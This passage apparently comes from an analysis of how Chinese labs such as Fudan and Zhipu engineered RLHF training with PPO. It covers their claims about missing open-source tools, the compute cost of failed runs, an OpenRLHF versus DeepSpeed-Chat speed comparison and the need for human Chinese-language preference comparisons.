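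The developers' own descriptions suggest that they contributed engineering. Zheng and colleagues cite the lack of open-source implementations and the cost of trial and error, and call RLHF "a valuable but lonely direction". Hou and colleagues write that, despite earlier work, building a practical system for ChatGLM revealed "unknown technical challenges", and that they built their framework from scratch.

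These statements come from people with a reason to stress how difficult their work was. Fudan's claim about missing software is also too strong if taken literally. Its own reference list includes *StackLLaMA*, a 2023 project in which Hugging Face researchers trained LLaMA with reinforcement learning and shared their code, and the RRHF team had run PPO with a public software library by April. But this code came with little guidance on what to do when a run failed. According to *DPO Meets PPO*, a later paper, open-source PPO was "still largely sub-optimal" even though the algorithm had done very well in leading closed models.

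The argument is more convincing given how much computing time a failed run would waste. One PPO run on Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter model took between about 3,000 and 9,200 processor-hours, so ten failed attempts would have used up to 92,000. Hou and colleagues tried, or at least evaluated, public software that splits models between processors differently, and judged it too slow for training all the parameters of a large model.

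Hu and colleagues later compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat, a Microsoft framework that they had tuned as well as they could. On 32 processors, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 prompts took 4,489 seconds with OpenRLHF and 10,407 seconds with DeepSpeed-Chat. OpenRLHF used faster software to generate answers and placed the four models on different processors, which left more memory for each. A laboratory with a fixed budget could now make more than twice as many attempts using the same formulas.

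Model size partly explains why the two cases differ. A university group with a 7-billion-parameter model could build on public papers, weights and software, and mainly needed to learn how to recognize and prevent a collapse. At 32 billion parameters, Zhipu had to decide how to divide each model between processors, and the American papers gave little help with that. At either size, groups lacked Chinese-language comparisons, which better software could not supply, so Fudan, Baichuan, Alibaba and Zhipu all had to pay people to compare answers.
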